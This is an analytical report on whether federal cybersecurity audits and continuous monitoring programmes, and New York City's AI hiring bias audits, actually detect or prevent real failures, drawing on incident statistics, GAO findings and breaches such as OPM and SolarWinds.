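Agencies separately report major incidents, which OMB defines as those likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public confidence and similar interests. These are closer to what an audit is supposed to prevent, but they are rare. According to ExecutiveGov, only three of the 28,581 incidents in 2019 were major, all of them within the Department of Homeland Security. There were three in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

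With numbers this small, even a large benefit would be hard to detect. Suppose that all 11 major incidents of 2023 had occurred at the 23 large civilian agencies, eight of which had effective programmes. If all 23 agencies faced the same risk, those eight would average 11 × 8/23, or 3.8 incidents. If an effective programme halved an agency's risk, the eight would average 2.3. The standard deviation from chance alone is about 1.6, so a researcher couldn't distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 85 major incidents, or about eight years at the 2023 rate.

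The individual cases are more informative than their number because they show what kind of check might have helped. At the Department of the Interior, a developer changed a security policy in a payroll and personnel system, which let some human resources staff see the records of employees at 36 other agencies. The change potentially affected about 147,000 people. Investigators found that nobody had done a privacy impact assessment after recent changes to the system's architecture. A document review could have found that the assessment was missing, and doing the assessment might have exposed the problem.

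Auditors were less likely to see the causes of other incidents. Two major incidents at the Department of Health and Human Services began on contractors' systems, and one of them exposed data on more than 2.8 million people. The Internal Revenue Service, part of the Treasury, published confidential tax forms because of a coding error. It fixed the error on the public server but left the forms on another server, and then accidentally published them again. At the Treasury's Office of Inspector General, which itself audits security, a state-sponsored attacker obtained an employee's password by phishing and had access to the account for about 15 hours. Other defences kept the attacker from reaching any information.

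Agencies with respectable audit scores also had breaches. To describe good practices, GAO chose five agencies from those that scored at least 15 of 25 possible points in their 2021 IG evaluations. Two of the five, Justice and Energy, had notable breaches in 2023. Attackers used ransomware against a system of the US Marshals Service, part of Justice, and Russian-linked hackers exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit on Energy's systems. Fifteen points is only an average of Level 3, so these breaches are weak evidence against the audits. They do show that such a score can offer little reassurance about a flaw in a supplier's software.

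### When an agency's own score changed

Pang and Tanriverdi's conference paper avoids one weakness of the yearly totals by following individual agencies. For fiscal 2012 to 2015, it includes both the number of incidents at each agency and the agency's IG score out of 100. The scores came from 91 metrics in ten areas and ranged from 19 to 99, with an average of 74. The analysis that includes these scores covers 23 agencies and 91 observations, each for one agency in one year.

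Comparing agencies directly would have been unfair, since some are far larger or more attractive to attackers than others. The number of incidents at one agency in one year ranged from 3 to 11,263. The model therefore compares each agency with itself in other years, using agency fixed effects to remove constant differences between agencies. Year fixed effects remove changes common to all agencies, such as a wave of attacks on the whole government. The model also controls for budget, staff, security spending and several other factors.

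Their main interest was in old computer systems, and this complicates the result for audits. They measured the share of each agency's IT budget over the previous five years that went on developing or modernising systems, as opposed to maintaining existing ones. They suspected that good security management matters more when systems are old, so they let the effect of the audit score depend on that share. In simplified form, the model is

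log(incidents) = *a* × score + *b* × share + *c* × (score × share) + other terms.

One extra point on the audit therefore changes log(incidents) by *a* + *c* × share. The coefficient *a*, which the paper reports in the row for the IG score, equals this effect only when the share is zero. The lowest share at any agency was about 5 per cent, and the average was about 23 per cent.

To get the effect at an average agency, one has to add 23 times *c*. But *c* is tiny, and the paper reports it to only three decimal places. A printed 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, so the amount to add could be from 0.011 to 0.034. The last column of the table shows the range this rounding allows. It leaves out sampling error, which would widen every range.

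| Type of incident | Effect of one point, zero new development (*a*) | Printed *c* | Possible effect at average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | −0.008 | 0.000 | −0.020 to +0.004 |
| Unauthorised access, total | −0.032 | 0.001 | −0.021 to +0.003 |
| Lost, stolen or confiscated equipment | −0.055 | 0.001 | −0.044 to −0.020 |
| Social engineering, including phishing | −0.034 | 0.000 | −0.046 to −0.022 |
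| Malicious code | −0.028 | 0.000 | −0.040 to −0.016 |
| Policy violations | +0.006 | 0.000 | −0.006 to +0.018 |

Audit scores are only weakly linked to the total number of incidents. Even at a share of zero, a score ten points higher is associated with only about 8 per cent fewer incidents, and the result is significant only at the loosest conventional threshold (p below 0.1). At an average share, rounding alone makes it impossible to tell whether higher scores go with more or fewer incidents.

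The result for lost equipment is much firmer. At an average share, an audit score ten points higher is associated with between 18 and 36 per cent fewer incidents. The associations for phishing and malicious code also remain negative. For unauthorised access as a whole, the range just crosses zero, but lost equipment and social engineering make up about 95 per cent of that category, so the true figure is probably negative too.

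Lost equipment accounts for two thirds of unauthorised access incidents, an average of 367 out of 551 per agency per year. Much of the apparent link between audit scores and "unauthorised access" is therefore a link between audit scores and missing laptops and phones. A security audit could plausibly track these losses, because an agency that keeps its inventories and procedures in order is also likely to keep hold of its laptops, but it is less clear that such an agency would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

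The estimates themselves are also open to doubt because the score and the incidents come from the same year, so the incidents could have affected the score. An IG who has just read about a run of incidents may mark the agency down, which would produce a negative link even if the audits had no predictive value. Pang and Tanriverdi argue that incidents are unlikely to have influenced past investment or the location of staff, but they make no such argument for the IG score.

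They calculated standard errors with a method designed for data with many time periods, but they had only four years of data. Because they tested nine types of incident, a few significant results could also have arisen by chance, though chance is unlikely to explain the strongest ones. As a check, they reran the main analysis with a Poisson model, which suits counts better, but they left out the IG score.

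The paper includes a second set of data, on breaches of personal information, which might have settled some of this, but the labels in those tables appear not to match the numbers. For example, one table for 2005 to 2016 lists a coefficient for the IG score, although the scores in the study cover only 2012 to 2015. Drawing any conclusion about audits from these tables would be unwise.

### Better detection and richer targets

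Write *N* for the number of incidents that occur at an agency, *d* for the share that it detects and reports, and *R* for the reported number. Then

*R* = *N* × *d*.

An agency's reported incidents can rise even as its security improves. If it has 100 incidents in a year and detects 30 per cent of them, it reports 30. If better defences cut the number of incidents to 80 the next year, and better monitoring detects 60 per cent of them, it reports 48, an increase of 60 per cent.

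The same problem affects the study of individual agencies. In logarithms, the equation becomes log *R* = log *N* + log *d*, so an estimate based on reported incidents combines a higher score's effects on prevention and detection. If agencies with rising scores also detect a larger share of incidents, the additional reports partly offset the reduction from prevention, and the audits look less useful than they are.

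The pattern across types of incident fits this explanation. The link with audit scores is strongest for lost equipment, where detection should matter little because people usually notice a missing laptop whether or not the agency has good monitoring. Policy violations include storing or emailing personal data without proper encryption, which often comes to light only if somebody looks. They are the only type in the table for which a higher score goes with slightly more incidents. Six coefficients can't prove the explanation, but they are a good reason not to conclude from the weak overall result that the audits don't work.

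Federal agencies were poor at detecting data theft for much of the period. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* summarises a White House report from three years after the OPM breach, which found that only 27 per cent of agencies could detect and investigate attempts to access large amounts of their data. If any of the other 73 per cent reported no such thefts, that could be because there were none or because the agency could not detect them.

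Agencies told OMB that the 2023 rise in reported incidents came mainly from better detection at their security operations centres, more automation and training, and changes in how they tracked incidents. Better classification also changed the figures. Reported phishing doubled from 3,011 incidents to 6,198, while incidents of other or unknown cause fell from 11,144 to 5,687. Some of the increase in phishing may be incidents that agencies would have classed as other or unknown the year before.

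The second difficulty is that attackers choose their targets. Pang and Tanriverdi borrow a model from the economics of crime in which an attacker proceeds only if the expected gain at least equals the cost of the attack plus the expected punishment. A department with valuable data may therefore suffer more attacks than a careless agency with nothing worth stealing. It may also invest more in security and earn better marks, so a simple comparison would make good marks appear to increase attacks. Fixed effects remove this bias only if an agency's value as a target stays the same during the study. That value could rise if, for instance, the agency gathered scattered records into one database.

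In the main model, 10 per cent more security spending goes with about 2 per cent more reported incidents. In the Poisson model, it goes with about 1 per cent fewer. More spending could increase detection, follow from more attacks, or prevent incidents. These influences are hard to separate, and the estimated balance among them evidently depends on the statistical method.

### The OPM breach

The strongest case for the audits comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the government's staff records. In June 2015, OPM announced that intruders had broken into its databases. In two related thefts, they took information on more than 22 million people, including Social Security numbers. Many of the files came from background investigations for security clearances, in which applicants disclose their debts, foreign contacts and medical history.

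OPM's inspector general had warned for years about the agency's management of information security, reporting a material weakness, the most serious category of finding, as early as fiscal 2007. Its FISMA audit for fiscal 2014, published in November 2014, found that 11 of the 21 systems due for a new authorisation to operate that year were running without one. The audit also found that OPM had no complete inventory of its servers, databases and network devices. None of its 47 major applications required staff to log in with the government's smart card, so a stolen password could be enough to get in.

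OPM's inspector general recommended that the director, Katherine Archuleta, consider shutting down the systems that lacked an authorisation, but she kept them running. Auditors had also reported the missing smart-card logins in earlier years. The intruders used a contractor's stolen credentials.

The intruders copied the background investigation files in the summer of 2014 and the personnel records in December. OPM discovered the intrusion in April 2015. The yearly audit for 2014 appeared in November, too late to prevent the first theft and about a month before the second, which left very little time to change the logins on dozens of applications. Earlier warnings had left enough time, but OPM had not fully acted on them.

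Some weaknesses that drew attention afterwards probably mattered less. Pang and Tanriverdi report that congressional investigators found the personnel database ran on a 30-year-old mainframe too outdated to encrypt its data. But Andy Ozment, a senior cybersecurity official at Homeland Security, told Congress in 2015 that encryption would not have helped in this case, because an intruder with valid credentials can read encrypted data as a normal user would.

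The OPM breach is weaker evidence for the value of audit scores than for the value of audits. The IGs of most large agencies report serious weaknesses every year. In fiscal 2022 they rated 15 of the 23 large civilian agencies ineffective, while only three agencies across the government had a major incident. If ratings and breaches were unrelated, about two thirds of the breached agencies would still have had a bad rating beforehand. The ratings alone gave no particular reason to pick out OPM.

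The auditors' detailed findings were much better than the rating. They had identified the missing safeguard that would have made a stolen password less useful, in time for OPM to act. This did not prevent the theft because OPM did not complete the repairs, and FISMA gives an inspector general no power to order them. The underlying problem persisted after the breach. In fiscal 2020, OPM was still at Level 1 for the group of metrics that includes the inventory of systems.

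### The breaches of 2026

Two departments had notable breaches in 2026. On 24 November the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks, disclosed that an intruder had accessed "a limited subset of its systems". FinCEN took some systems offline as a precaution, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Treasury's financial crime unit hit by cyber intrusion*. Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, reports that investigators had found no evidence that the intruder reached its databases of bank reports or company ownership.

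A week later, leaders of four financial regulators assured House lawmakers that they were being "vigilant" (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). Such assurances are easy to give. The Treasury had already reported the two major incidents of 2023 and suffered further breaches in 2024 and 2025, which officials attributed to Chinese state-backed groups. That record could reflect poor security, or it could reflect more attacks, since the department holds some of the most valuable financial data in the government. Its breach history alone doesn't show which.

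The other breach involved the Homeland Security Information Network, which federal, state and local officials use to share intelligence and coordinate emergency responses. Hackers reached its servers in late May and early June, while officials were using it to prepare for and support the football World Cup. SC Media's *DHS investigating breach of intelligence sharing platform* (2026) describes the exposed information as sensitive but unclassified. The full extent of the exposure was still unclear in July.

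Homeland Security's inspector general rated the department's programme effective for fiscal 2020, but that rating is too old to count as a failed prediction about 2026. Even a recent rating would be hard to test against this breach, because it would cover the whole department and the intruders entered one network. A fair test would compare that network's last rating before the breach with those of similar networks that intruders did not enter.

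Homeland Security first detected suspicious activity in mid-to-late May but twice ruled it a false positive before confirming the breach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*). The department had the warning it needed within days of the intrusion or sooner, but its staff misjudged it.

The department may also have been late to notify Congress. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* that a person familiar with a GAO review of this and other incidents expected GAO to criticise the delay. An auditor could check each year whether the department has a procedure for reviewing alerts and whether staff follow it. To find out how often staff dismiss real attacks, the auditor would have to re-examine a sample of alerts they had marked as false, or stage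 an attack and see how they responded.

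## What changed when federal agencies moved to continuous monitoring?

Since about 2008, federal agencies have gone from reviewing many of their safeguards every year or every three years to checking them monthly, weekly or daily. The State Department moved early, and its staff found and fixed known weaknesses faster. Nobody has shown that any agency suffered fewer intrusions as a result. Most of the new checks were control monitoring, which tracks safeguards rather than intruders, so their data could not show whether intrusions had fallen.

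### The State Department's risk scores

The State Department had good reason to try something new. In the first five years of congressional letter grades, it received four Fs and a D-minus. Its written security reviews also went out of date quickly. Two scans of its network 15 days apart showed 150 to 200 significant software changes a week, or about 24,000 over the three years between full reviews.

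The State Department responded with iPost, a dashboard that gathered results from automated tools for the Windows computers on its main unclassified network. iPost gave each computer points for every weakness the tools found, so a higher score was worse. It divided a site's total by the number of computers so that managers could compare a small consulate with a large embassy. It then converted the average into a grade from A+ to F. In *Federal Information Security*, the department's security chief, Streufert (2010), told a House subcommittee that iPost recalculated daily which repairs were most important and sent senior managers a grade every month.

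The programme scored ten kinds of weakness. The table shows five of them, with the points recorded in GAO's audit of iPost, *Information Security* (2011).

| Weakness | Points, August 2010 |
|---|---|
| Known vulnerability | 0.01 to 10 each, by severity |
| Missing patch | 3 (low risk) to 10 (critical) |
| Out-of-date antivirus file | 6 a day, after 6 days' grace |
| User password more than 60 days old | 1 a day |
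| Computer missed by vulnerability scans | 5 after 15 days, then 1 more every 7 days |

For vulnerabilities, the department started from a public severity scale that runs from 0 to 10. If it had simply added the ratings, two flaws of severity 4 would have counted as much as one of severity 8, which it considered far more dangerous. It therefore cubed each rating *s* and divided by 100:

points = *s*³ / 100.

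A flaw of severity 4 scores 0.64 and a flaw of severity 8 scores 5.12, so an administrator gains as much from fixing one flaw of severity 8 as from fixing eight of severity 4.

The department said that measured risk fell by nearly 90 per cent at overseas sites and by 89 per cent at domestic ones in the year to July 2009. By July 2010 it put the overall reduction at 93 per cent. Continuous monitoring also let the department change everyone's priorities at short notice, which a yearly audit does not. After the "Operation Aurora" attack on Google became public in January 2010, the department had to patch Internet Explorer on 94,200 workstations. It set aside the usual ten-point scale and gave the missing patch a special threat designation.

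### What the lower scores meant

Some of the improvement was real. GAO concluded that iPost helped officials find and fix vulnerabilities faster, though it gave no figure for the change. Of the 40 officials who answered GAO's survey, 31 looked at iPost at least once a week and 34 found it very or moderately helpful for identifying vulnerabilities. The sample was not representative, but an official who checks a list of vulnerabilities every week is likely to fix more of them than one who sees an audit report once a year.

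At first, a site could earn an A+ with an average of 40 points per computer, equivalent to four vulnerabilities of the highest severity on every machine. The department admitted that this was "hardly laudable" but defended it as a way to get managers started, since failing everyone would have shown no progress. When too many sites had As and Bs, the department began to make the same grades three times harder to earn.

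Scores could also change without any repair. In March 2009 embassies complained that they were being penalized for an outdated version of Java in software that only headquarters could update. The department moved the points to headquarters, which was fair to the embassies but did not fix the flaw. Such transfers can't explain why scores fell at both overseas and domestic sites. But GAO warned that because the department transferred points and curved scores, a lower score did not necessarily indicate less risk.

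A computer's score could even improve if scans kept missing it, because iPost eventually deleted its old results and added points for the missed scans instead. For a computer with three vulnerabilities of severity 10, iPost would replace 30 points with a penalty that started at 5 and rose by one point a week. Other components of the score might add points, but on vulnerabilities alone the computer would look much safer.

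The points were a rough guide to danger. An antivirus file four days past its grace period counted for 24 points, more than two vulnerabilities of the highest severity combined. The department could not show GAO how far it had considered the likelihood or harm of an attack when it set these values. It had chosen the ten components it scored largely because existing tools could measure them. iPost therefore left out the network's roughly 5,000 routers and switches, along with its firewalls, mainframes and databases.

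The data had large gaps even for the Windows computers. Streufert had told Congress that the programme scanned every connected machine at least every 36 hours on eight security factors. For vulnerabilities, GAO found a weekly schedule that the department rarely met in full. It examined 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010:

- 7 per cent reached every Windows computer at the site.
- 54 per cent reached between 80 and 99 per cent of them.
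- 28 per cent reached fewer than 40 per cent.

Ten of the 15 sites had at least one week when the scan reached no computers. At six sites, iPost penalised computers for missing scans when the scans had been done but the results arrived late. In the department's own reports, the number of computers under monitoring ranged from 84,000 to 121,000. These checks date from a year after the 89 per cent fall, so they don't show how complete the earlier scans were, but they make such a precise figure hard to trust.

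Meanwhile, the number of attacks the department recorded rose from 2,104 in 2008 to more than 3,000 in the first half of 2010 alone, nearly three times the earlier rate. This shows that measured risk and recorded attacks can move in opposite directions, but not that iPost failed. Attackers may have tried harder, and staff may have reported more of what they saw.

There is also a mathematical reason not to expect intrusions to fall in step with the score. Suppose a network has 1,000 computers with one serious flaw each, and an intruder has an independent 2 per cent chance of getting into any one of them. An intruder who tries them all is almost certain to get in somewhere. If staff repair 900 of the machines, the chance of at least one success among the other 100 is

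1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

The repairs cut the score by 90 per cent but the chance of a break-in to the network by only 13 percentage points. They are still worth making because they reduce the expected number of compromised machines from 20 to 2. But a department that counts break-ins rather than compromised machines would see little change.

### Monthly reports and the official guidance

OMB launched CyberScope, an online system for collecting agencies' security data, in October 2009. Agencies still reported on FISMA yearly at first, but in 2011 they had to begin sending automated reports every month. The monthly deadline was meant to force them to automate. Wilson quotes a security vendor's chief scientist in *Despite Stiffer Reporting Requirements, Many Agencies Still Slow To Implement Continuous Monitoring*, who explained that an agency that reports monthly "can't do it with people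 pushing paper".

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the method in Special Publication 800-137, which it issued in draft in December 2010 and in final form in September 2011. An agency first defines a monitoring strategy, then chooses what to measure and how often. It collects the data, analyses and reports them, decides how to respond to each weakness, and periodically revises the strategy. The agency may repair a weakness or accept the risk.

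NIST uses "continuous" to mean often enough to support decisions about risk. A continuous programme could therefore include daily checks of antivirus files and yearly checks of server room locks. This is sensible, because locks change less often than software, but it also means that two agencies with "continuous monitoring" may monitor their systems very differently.

Many agencies were not ready for continuous monitoring. According to Wilson, GAO found weaknesses in it at 17 of 24 large agencies for fiscal 2010, including two that had no programme at all. Inspectors general at nine agencies reported that key officials were not getting information such as status reports on the results. Wilson quotes a policy specialist who blamed some of the delay on contractors with a "vested interest" in the old paperwork. Others who pressed for automation, including two of the vendors in the same article,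 had an interest in selling it.

A 2012 survey of federal officials by the security company nCircle suggests that the monthly reports did not help much at first. Asked whether continuous monitoring had measurably reduced risk at their agency, 49 per cent said no, 27 per cent said yes and 24 per cent didn't know, according to Route Fifty's *CyberScope falls flat on improving IT security, feds say*. The article's summary refers to "most" officials, which is true only of those who gave a definite answer, 64 per cent of whom said no.

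The survey is weak evidence because the article gives no sample size, the answers are opinions, and nCircle sold monitoring tools. nCircle's Karen Cummins gave a more useful explanation. She thought the government was measuring whether agencies could generate a data stream in the required format, not whether they used the data. She still believed that monitoring could greatly reduce risk, and cited the State Department as an example.

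Homeland Security officials followed up by going through the monthly data with agencies in meetings called CyberStat reviews. But 32 per cent of the respondents said their agency had not yet had one, and 54 per cent didn't know whether the reviews had improved security. Only 6 per cent said they had, and another 6 per cent said they had not.

### Bejtlich's objection

Richard Bejtlich, a security specialist, thought better reports would not solve the problem. In a 2011 post on his TaoSecurity blog, *Why DIARMF, "Continuous Monitoring," and other FISMA-isms Fail*, he agreed that frequent checks were "a great idea" but objected that they still checked only controls. An intruder could have complete command of a computer that appeared green on the dashboard because its patches and settings were in order.

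Bejtlich compared the old system to a football club that measures each player's height, weight and sprint time on joining and again three years later. Under the new system, the club takes the same measurements every hour and displays them on a website. The club doesn't know the score of the game in either case. Bejtlich assumed that prevention eventually fails against a capable adversary, so he wanted agencies to focus on detecting intruders and responding to them.

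Several readers replied in the comments. One, who had apparently written the article that provoked the post, argued that FISMA was only one part of the defence. In his version of the analogy it was "a defensive coordinator, not the head coach", and other government teams were already watching for attacks. A second said the government had started with patches and settings because it knew how to assess them, and that monitoring of attacks would follow. A third argued that controls make a successful attack less likely even though they can't rule one out.

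The State Department's practice supports the first reply. Streufert described a network monitoring centre that watched for intrusions around the clock, an incident response team, and analysts who studied attackers' methods. These were separate from iPost, so the objection is much stronger against the dashboard than against the department's defences as a whole.

It is also a fair criticism of the government's priorities. The monthly reports gave OMB and Homeland Security far more data on controls than on intruders, and officials tend to work on what their superiors can see. Another commenter on the post worried that leaders would chase "100% compliance" and leave technical staff too little time to analyse intrusion attempts. The third reply is correct, but it answers a different point. A patch may keep an intruder out, but a record of its installation can't reveal an intruder who came in another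 way.

### From sensors to dashboards

Homeland Security based its 2010 design for monitoring and risk scoring partly on the State Department's work. It later adopted a new name, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), to put more emphasis on using the data. CDM offered tools and services to the rest of the civilian government through a common purchasing agreement, so each agency did not have to build its own system like iPost.

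In CDM, sensors on an agency's network scan for devices, software, missing patches and unsafe settings. Other software combines the results into a record for each device and sends the records to the agency's dashboard, where staff can see which machines need work. A federal dashboard collects data from all the agencies. The first phase covered what was on the network. Later phases were to cover who had access to it, what was happening on it and how agencies protected their data.

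Progress was slow. In autumn 2014, the federal dashboard did not yet exist, according to Route Fifty's *Hoping higher FISMA scores mean more than compliance*. Homeland Security had invited quotes for two of the six purchase orders it planned for the first phase. Patrick Howard, a former federal security chief working on Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) for a contractor, said many agencies didn't know what services the programme offered.

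One clear gain was that the sensors found many devices missing from agencies' own inventories, according to Homeland Security officials. Agencies can't patch machines they don't know about, and auditors had complained about incomplete inventories for years. A document review can show that an inventory is missing or out of date, but filling in the gaps requires a network scan.

In 2020 the Government Accountability Office audited the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. All three agencies said the programme had improved their awareness of what was on their networks. But the contractors who installed the tools had not always given each device a unique identifier, so the tools did not count hardware accurately. The agencies also did not consistently compare their settings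 with the federal benchmarks.

Such errors affect every percentage on a dashboard. Suppose an agency has 100 laptops and has patched 80 of them. If the tools count each patched laptop twice, the dashboard shows 160 patched out of 180, or 89 per cent. Each daily update would repeat the error, which would also carry over to the federal dashboard.

### Ongoing authorisation

The new data were also supposed to replace the paperwork that agencies had to complete every three years to renew each system's authorisation to operate. In November 2013, OMB's memorandum M-14-03 set a timetable for moving to ongoing authorisation, in which the authorising official relies on current monitoring results and reconsiders the decision as the risk changes. Agencies had until 28 February 2014 to adopt a monitoring strategy.

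With continuous monitoring, a decision no longer rests on a description of the system from up to three years earlier. The danger is that nobody makes a decision at all, because a dashboard can show the same warning for a year without requiring anyone to sign anything, whereas an expiry date forces an official to look at the system again.

GAO had found an early case of this at the State Department. The department had granted exceptions for some weaknesses for a year or more, but had not recorded them in the network's plan for correcting weaknesses. GAO wanted the department to include iPost results in its security documents so that the responsible official would know about the risks and formally accept them. The department refused and, according to GAO, gave no reason. It also rejected a separate request to document how it kept the iPost data accurate, arguing that more documentation was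 of doubtful value because its three-yearly reports had been out of date before anyone could put them in "three-ring binders".

The department was right that a report every three years couldn't keep up with 150 changes a week. But an official can't accept a risk without knowing about it, and local administrators had no authority to accept it on the department's behalf. Ongoing authorisation works only if the monitoring system sends such risks to someone with the authority to decide whether to accept them.

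### What the federal sensors missed in 2020

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds's network management program. SolarWinds had begun distributing the update in March. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service and said it had compromised nine federal agencies.

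Control monitoring was little help against this attack. The update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, and no vulnerability database listed the hidden code. Agencies that installed the update promptly would have scored better on a check for current, approved software than agencies that neglected it. Bejtlich had described a very similar case nine years earlier.

But the government's monitoring for intruders failed too. Homeland Security's EINSTEIN system compared traffic entering and leaving civilian agencies' networks with patterns from known attacks. The intruders used new code and new servers, so EINSTEIN had no pattern to match. Other teams were watching for attacks, but mainly for ones they had seen before.

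FireEye, itself a victim, found the intrusion after an alert that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. Its staff asked the employee, who had not registered it. This was a different kind of behaviour monitoring, in which an alert flagged an unusual event inside the network and a person followed it up.

An executive order of May 2021 required civilian agencies to deploy software that watches individual computers for suspicious activity. It also required them to share detailed CDM records with CISA, the part of Homeland Security that runs the programme, because the federal dashboard had until then received mainly summaries.

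### Cloud services and FedRAMP 20x

Agencies now keep much of their data on cloud companies' computers, where they can't simply install their own sensors. Since 2011, a programme called FedRAMP has assessed these services once for the whole government, so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. Under its older process, known as Rev5, providers filled in Word and Excel templates and reported the results of monthly vulnerability scans.

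FedRAMP 20x, which the General Services Administration announced in March 2025, requires providers to automatically generate security data that software can review. FedScoop reports that providers must use automation to update their certification packages as changes occur. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* contrasts this with "artisanal hand-crafted documents".

The same rules drop the phrase "continuous monitoring" for most of what providers do, because it had "become synonymous with 'vulnerability scans'". The new term is "ongoing certification", and providers that fail to meet its requirements lose their certification. FedRAMP has also replaced the plans in which providers promised to fix known weaknesses with a list of accepted weaknesses. It says providers had mostly used the plans to tolerate weaknesses for long periods anyway. Listing the accepted weaknesses is more honest, but doesn't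 by itself get them fixed.

The new scheme's rules took effect on 4 July 2026, and enforcement begins in January 2027. On 2 November, FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full 20x certification in Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that it went to the AI company Perplexity. A pilot for Class D, the highest level, is due by March 2027. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. Too few services are fully certified to tell yet whether 20x prevents more failures than Rev5.

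Agencies must still monitor the parts of a cloud system they are responsible for and read what the provider sends them. In June 2026, GAO reported on eight cloud systems at four agencies and found this work complete for both of the Transportation Department's systems and one of the State Department's. State could not show that it had reviewed the provider's security reports for its other system. Veterans Affairs had no evidence that it collected or reviewed audit logs, the records of who did what on a system, for either of its two systems. The Small Business Administration had not shown that it used scanning tools on either of its systems, or that it had carried out its monitoring plan for one of them.

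GAO's sample is too small to represent the government, and its audit was largely a document review, so an agency that monitored a system without keeping records would have looked the same as one that did nothing. Veterans Affairs officials said they did carry out monthly reviews. State, which pioneered continuous monitoring, said a department-wide programme covered its system but the responsible teams had moved in a reorganisation. Even so, it could not produce evidence that anyone was reading one provider's reports.

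The Homeland Security inspector general found a more widespread problem in September 2026. A December 2024 CISA directive had given civilian agencies until June 2025 to adopt secure settings for their cloud applications, such as requiring multifactor authentication and blocking outdated login methods. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies (86 per cent) had not adopted all the mandatory settings. In February 2026, 78 agencies (76 per cent) still had not.

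These figures may overstate the danger, because an agency that missed one setting counts the same as one that missed them all. The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. The Office of Personnel Management's auditors had the same problem before the 2015 breach. Even if settings are checked every day, someone with authority over the system still has to correct them.

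### Why there is no before-and-after figure

It is hard to estimate how continuous monitoring affected incidents because it has no single start date. The State Department was grading its sites by July 2008, most other agencies began monthly reports in 2011, and CDM tools arrived in stages from the mid-2010s. An agency might scan its laptops weekly for years before it scanned its servers, and the scans at State show that a programme already in operation could miss most of a site's computers.

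Under the 2016 reporting rule, agencies also stopped reporting incidents that had no impact. This cut the number of reported incidents by 60 per cent just as CDM was spreading, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make the sensors seem responsible for a fall that came largely from the rule.

If the agencies under CDM's first purchase orders received their tools well before the others, researchers could use the agencies still waiting as a control group. But Homeland Security expected to issue the remaining orders in fiscal 2015, which left little time before the counting rule changed. The new rule would also have affected some agencies more than others, because some had reported far more harmless incidents.

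Better monitoring detects more incidents, so the early adopters might also have reported more than the control group even if they suffered fewer. Counting only incidents that people notice without sensors, such as lost laptops, might avoid this problem, but a system that checks patches and settings has little effect on how often people lose laptops.

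## Do periodic AI audits and risk reports find real failures?

Periodic reviews of AI have found missing safeguards, careless enforcement and weak arguments for safety. They have been worse at finding systems that were already failing. People mostly discovered those failures through tests, log searches or visible damage. No study found so far links AI audit results to later failure rates. The available evidence comes from cases where a reviewer's conclusions can be compared with what someone else found.

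### Hiring audits in New York City

Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools in New York City since July 2023. That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites for the audits, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice telling applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

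The other 95 per cent may not have broken the law, because it leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including a person's judgement. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

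An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied, but not those that broke the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the Comptroller criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy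 of its compliance reviews.

According to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Those are the employers a regulator most needs to find. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

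The Comptroller's work, itself a periodic audit, found a real failure of enforcement. But the 17 instances concern whether employers met the law's requirements and don't show that any of the 32 companies' tools treated applicants unfairly.

### What the required ratio leaves out

The main figure in a New York bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

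If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with a ratio of 0.3.

The impact ratio in a Local Law 144 audit compares groups and doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.0 for every large group. The ratio also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. In 2023, the federal employment regulator reached its first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in a case about a system that automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit of that system would not have had to cover age.

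Auditors may also leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because ratios based on a few people are unreliable. In the published audits, these exclusions removed 20 per cent of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

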